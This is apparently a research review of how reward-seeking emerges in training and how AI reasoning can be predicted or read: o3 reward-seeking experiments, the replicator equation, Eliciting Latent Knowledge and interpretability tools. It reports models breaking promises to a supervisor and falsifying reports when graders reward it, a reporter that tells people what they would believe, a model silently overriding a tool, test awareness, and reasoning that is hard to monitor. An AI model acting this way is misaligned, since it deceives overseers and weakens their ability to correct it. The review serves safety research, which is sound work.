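The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They tested two other coding style choices besides quotation marks and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another in pairs, using 36 retrained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive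 to the documents.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
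|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to weak training of that model. The rise across the o3 run was also uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main sets of tasks. These results are good reasons not to treat the size of the gap as a precise measure of reward-seeking, though the upward trend is hard to dismiss.

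The method also depends on at least a modest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it works only if the model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect a match because "user", "grader" and "developer" are "natural abstractions" for a model in that position. They chose EU law as a comparison because it has no natural place in the model's situation. A model whose concept of its grader was very different from ours might be a strong reward-seeker and still respond little to the documents.

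### Why a trait spreads

The simplest mathematical account of such a trend comes from evolutionary biology. Let p be the probability that a model uses some strategy on a given attempt, r₁ its average reward when it does, and r₀ its average reward when it doesn't. The replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

Suppose a model starts out using a strategy 1% of the time, and the strategy earns 0.1 more reward than the alternatives. The model will use it half the time after 46 units of training and 99% of the time after 92. If the strategy earns the same reward as the alternatives, its share stays at 1% however long training lasts.

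*Physics of RL* extends this kind of equation to many training environments at once. A model gets better at each strategy with practice, and practice in one environment can help in others. Reward-seeking can then win either by earning more reward from the start or by improving faster and catching up.

The number of environments affects which strategy training selects. Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training, and each round gives it practice at both a general strategy and a local trick specific to that round's environment. A trick succeeds with probability n/(n + 50) after n rounds in its own environment. The general strategy is harder to learn and succeeds with probability n/(n + 400) after n rounds, but rounds in every environment count towards it.

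| Number of environments | Success of the local tricks | Success of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 71% |
| 8 | 71% | 71% |
| 20 | 50% | 71% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row, but the general strategy wins once there are more than eight environments.

In the theoretical model in *Physics of RL*, a greater variety of training environments can make up for a strategy's initial rarity. The less often an AI reasons about its reward at first, the more environments it takes for that reasoning to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. This assumes that reward-seeking improves skill on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as tricks specific to one environment do.

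Commenters questioned both the assumptions and the interpretation. One suspected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill in each environment, and so would add a burden with little benefit. The commenter also noted that arithmetic works across environments too. Varied environments may therefore favour many general skills that developers want, along with reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes the idea beyond a toy model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They verified it on several training pipelines and models.

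The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but they do not test it. Højmark and colleagues followed one run over time, so their results don't show whether a less varied run of the same length would have produced less reward-seeking. A direct test would compare runs that use the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments.

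### From traits to algorithms

Many different algorithms could produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. The two kinds of model would make the same choices under a grader that had power over them, but might behave very differently once it had none. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several things a model could pursue with about equal success in training. For example, one model might aim for a high score and another for whatever makes training reinforce its behaviour. These models would behave differently if a developer recorded a score but didn't train on it.

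We also have to decide what training is selecting. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that treating circuits inside a network as competitors gives very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit. Researchers can count the trait "sides with the grader" without deciding what counts as a circuit, but "searches backward from the goal" is harder to count because someone first has to find the search inside the network.

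Researchers can predict how well a model will reason after training without knowing which algorithm it will use. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single dominant direction in the change to a model's weights accounts for most of its improvement in reasoning. Researchers can extrapolate this direction from early training and reach the final performance in fewer steps.

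Present methods can therefore predict some broad traits, such as a preference for crosses over red things or a growing tendency to side with the grader. They can't yet predict a reasoning algorithm in any detail, and the replicator equation shows why this is harder. If two algorithms earn the same reward in every training environment, r₁ − r₀ is zero and reward favors neither. Which one training selects then depends on how common each was at the start and on side pressures, such as how much computation each requires. To predict the outcome, we would have to measure those differences before training, and they can be very small. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs differed only in a few random starting values and in how the examples were grouped.

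## What can be predicted or read of a more capable system's reasoning

If a few random starting values can change which strategy a network learns, nobody is likely to predict the exact algorithm of a more capable system, but people may not need to. Suppose an AI system controls the dam above a town, and a storm is approaching. The engineers might want to know whether the system will notice a jammed gate (its knowledge), whether the town will stay dry (the outcome), which gates the system will open and when (its steps), or how it would react to an earthquake during the storm (its behaviour in new situations). Some of these questions are much easier to answer than others.

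### Four things to predict

A system's knowledge depends mostly on its evidence and its concepts, and less on its algorithm, except for facts that take a lot of calculation. For example, a jammed water gate lets less water through and strains its motor, which affects the readings of several sensors. If there is one right set of concepts, a capable system that predicts these readings well should have the concept of a jammed gate. If there are several good sets, it might instead have the concept "gate that passes too little water", which also covers a gate blocked by branches. Engineers would then have to check which concept it uses.

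To predict the outcome, the engineers need to know what the system is trying to achieve and whether it is capable enough to succeed. They have to state the goal in their own concepts, which the system may not share. If it does share them, "keep the town dry" can mean the same thing to both. Otherwise, the system might have learned to keep the town's flood gauges reading "dry", which has the same result until a gauge breaks and fails to register a flood. Any good enough planner should reach the goal, so the choice of algorithm matters mainly when time is short or the problem is very hard.

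The steps in a system's plan are harder to predict than what the plan must achieve. Suppose an AI system controls a dam, and a coming storm will bring 5 million cubic metres of water to a reservoir with room for 3 million. Engineers can predict that any plan that prevents an overflow will release at least 2 million, without knowing anything about the system's algorithm. But if the dam has five gates that each release 100,000 cubic metres an hour, the system needs 20 of the 60 gate-hours available before the storm, and there are about four quadrillion ways to choose them. Shared concepts would help the engineers describe a schedule, but wouldn't let them predict which one the system will pick.

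Two systems with the same concepts and goal can behave differently in a new situation if they use different algorithms. Mapper and Stepper, for example, shared a map and a destination but behaved differently once a block appeared in the last column. Two concepts that had always matched can also differ for the first time, as the town's condition and its gauge readings would if an earthquake broke the gauges. Knowing which strategies training favours narrows down how a system might reason, but so far only in broad traits.

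### Predicting a win but not the moves

Yudkowsky has long used chess to show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Under the standard rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. Someone who knows only the two ratings can therefore predict the result with confidence. Predicting the moves is another matter. An observer who guesses each move correctly half the time has about one chance in a trillion of getting 40 in a row.

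Anyone who could always predict a game-playing program's next move could play as well as the program by making that move. So a much weaker player must fail to predict at least some of the moves that make the program stronger.

This argument assumes that the program is trying to win and that winning is possible. A program that is teaching a child might lose on purpose, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king left. The argument also relies on the rules of chess defining checkmate exactly, so that the same outcome counts as a win for both the observer and the program. The dam's engineers have no exact definition of "keep the town dry" to guarantee that kind of agreement.

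Even when all of this holds, the prediction covers only the outcomes included in the goal. We can't predict from the ratings how many pawns will be left at the end of the game. Similarly, we can be confident that the town will stay dry without knowing whether the system will flood the farms downstream.

### What the system believes, or what a person would conclude

If people can't predict a system's plan, they could ask the system what the plan will do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it may be hard to train a system to answer honestly. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera view and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

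A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera could produce a perfect video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have some information about the tampering, although the video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge.

Developers could try to find out what the predictor has inferred by adding a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" uses the predicted video to infer what a person watching it would conclude.

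Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions, and people have answered them all correctly. Both reporters get every question right, so training does not favor the direct translator. If people had answered ten questions wrong, the human simulator would still score 1,000, because it copies their mistakes, while the direct translator would score 990. If a theft fooled everyone, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would report that it is still there.

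Building a direct translator requires finding which parts of the AI's model correspond to which human concepts, a problem called ontology identification. For example, a predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". Translation is simple here, because a program could search all the points for the diamond and check which description fits. It would be harder if the AI forecast society using principles that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's way of modelling the world contains nothing that a person would recognize as an abstraction.

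"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training methods and looks for a case in which each one fails. One method has people operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operators know which trick they used, so they can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. But a reporter could get these cases right by simulating an unusually thorough person who checks for every trick that people know. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

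Another method penalizes complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Suppose it takes a billion bits to describe human reasoning and 20 bits to translate each variable in the predictor. With 10 million variables, the translator takes 200 million bits and is much simpler than the simulator. With 100 million variables, it takes 2 billion bits, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

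Developers could also reward reporters whose answers depend on details of the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this can fail. A human simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without reporting what the predictor had inferred.

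Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in even one plausible case. Their argument therefore shows that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show that training usually produces a human simulator. They found some methods harder to rule out. One is to penalize computation, which could favor a direct translator because it can reuse work the predictor has already done, while a human simulator has to reason about the video from scratch.

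### Where natural latents would help

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems bear on whether a direct translator exists. Suppose the diamond's location is a natural latent over some observations, the AI's predictor predicts those observations exactly as people do, and the predictor's state accounts for how the observations are related. Then the location must be a function of that state.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects that if the natural abstraction hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts will have a fairly short translation into a strong AI's internal terms. A complexity penalty would then be more likely to favour the direct translator. If the hypothesis fails badly, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the system. In that case, he thinks, tools for reading the system would find only weak correlations that stop holding in new situations.

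The theorems help much less with the theft itself. Suppose the vault has a camera, a scale and a laser, and a thief sometimes fools all three at once. Each sensor shows only whether the vault appears to contain a diamond. The natural latent over the three sensors is therefore this appearance, which is what a human simulator reports. The diamond itself could be a natural latent only over a wider set of observations, such as one that includes the contents of the thief's bag.

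The theorems also guarantee little when an AI predicts better than people do, for example if it can think of a theft that no person would foresee. They don't limit how much computation a translation takes, either.

A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a system whose concepts had no translation into ours couldn't learn physics from our textbooks and would have to rediscover it by experiment. This suggests that an AI trained on human writing has something that corresponds to the concepts in that writing. The argument doesn't cover concepts the AI has formed beyond what people know.

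### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may be able to learn some of those new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became much better at chess than any person by playing only against itself. They developed a method to extract concepts from the program's internal activity, looked for ones that human play lacked, and checked that another network could learn each concept from examples.

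They then taught the concepts to four top grandmasters using chess positions that illustrated them. The players first tried to solve some positions on their own, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after the lessons.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp. That supports the useful hypothesis, because a very different learner found concepts that people could also use. But the study tested only four players, and some of their improvement might have come from practice. The researchers had also selected concepts that were teachable, so we can't infer what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Chess makes teaching easier too, because the pieces, rules and goal are the same for the grandmasters and the program.

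Learning a concept from AlphaZero is also different from learning its algorithm. A grandmaster might understand why a quiet move is strong without being able to carry out the search the program used to find it.

### Whether a network has one right set of features

Reading a system's concepts at scale requires finding them automatically, and researchers often use sparse autoencoders to do this. If a network had one correct set of features and sparse autoencoders reliably found it, two autoencoders trained on the same network should produce the same set.

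Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. On the language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30% of the features in a set of roughly 131,000. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes in 2025 and found that larger ones captured some features that smaller ones had missed. They could also break features down further, for example by splitting a feature for "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

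Both results may reflect a limitation of the tool rather than a lack of definite concepts in the network, since different sets of features can reconstruct the same activity about equally well, much as different pairs of factors can fit the same test scores. But researchers who find a feature for "Einstein" still can't assume it is one of the network's basic units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons. Many had given up on neurons because some seemed to do unrelated jobs. A famous one in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary flaws in the network's architecture and in the tools for studying it. The share of easily interpreted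 neurons in the classifier's last layer rose from almost none to 99% to 100% after improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that individual neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". If this holds up, researchers could describe a network without depending on the random starting values of a second network trained to interpret it. The finding wouldn't establish that concepts are unique, because two networks trained separately can have different neurons. Describing every neuron well also isn't the same as understanding the algorithm, just as a list of what each part of an engine does might not explain how the engine runs.

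### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers at Anthropic have tried translating a network's activity directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy receives the numbers that represent the model's internal state at some point in a text and describes them in words. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

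This avoids one problem with the vault's reporter. No person grades the descriptions, so training doesn't directly reward the writer for saying what a person would conclude. *LatentQA* instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's activity, which requires examples with answers. Collecting those examples is a major difficulty, especially when people don't know what the model is thinking.

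But a description can be partly false even if it helps with reconstruction. The descriptions often include invented details about the model's input, and further training didn't reduce this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and check them by other methods.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. In another test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for ending a rhyme, then used the difference between the two descriptions to alter the model's internal state. This changed the rhyme about half the time.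 So the descriptions can sometimes reveal a step in the model's reasoning before the model takes it.

These descriptions can also reveal what a model knows. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, there were signs that Claude recognized it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The paper also had AI auditors look for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

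Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions can't currently show which algorithm a model uses or how its representations combine from one layer to the next. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. If a system had a concept that people lack, the description might only hint at it, and the concept could lie in the 20% to 40% of the variation that the reconstruction misses.

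Other tools read the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning, such as the subtotals in a sum with several stages. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that converts a layer's activity into words with a single linear map. It identified these quantities more reliably than two earlier versions. Knowing the subtotals narrows down the possible algorithms, though several methods of addition could produce the same subtotals.

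Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

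One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating models' internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

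### The things people value, and human values

Reading a system's concepts could also help people give it a goal. Wentworth once estimated about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, and later raised his estimate to at least 85%. He is less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures.

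Two people may agree on what privacy and safety are but disagree about how much privacy to give up for a safer street. An AI could learn both concepts from the world, but facts about streets don't determine how to weigh one against the other. It would have to learn the tradeoff from people, and different people would teach it different answers.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an AI that predicts people well to represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Another commenter objects that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The first replies that a good predictor would represent both, since what people say about their values also affects what they do. It might even represent the values people are trying and failing to describe, just as knowing the right answer to a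 maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

The same commenter sees no reason to expect the AI to adopt these values. But if researchers could find these values inside the AI, they could start from them when specifying what they want a more capable system to do.
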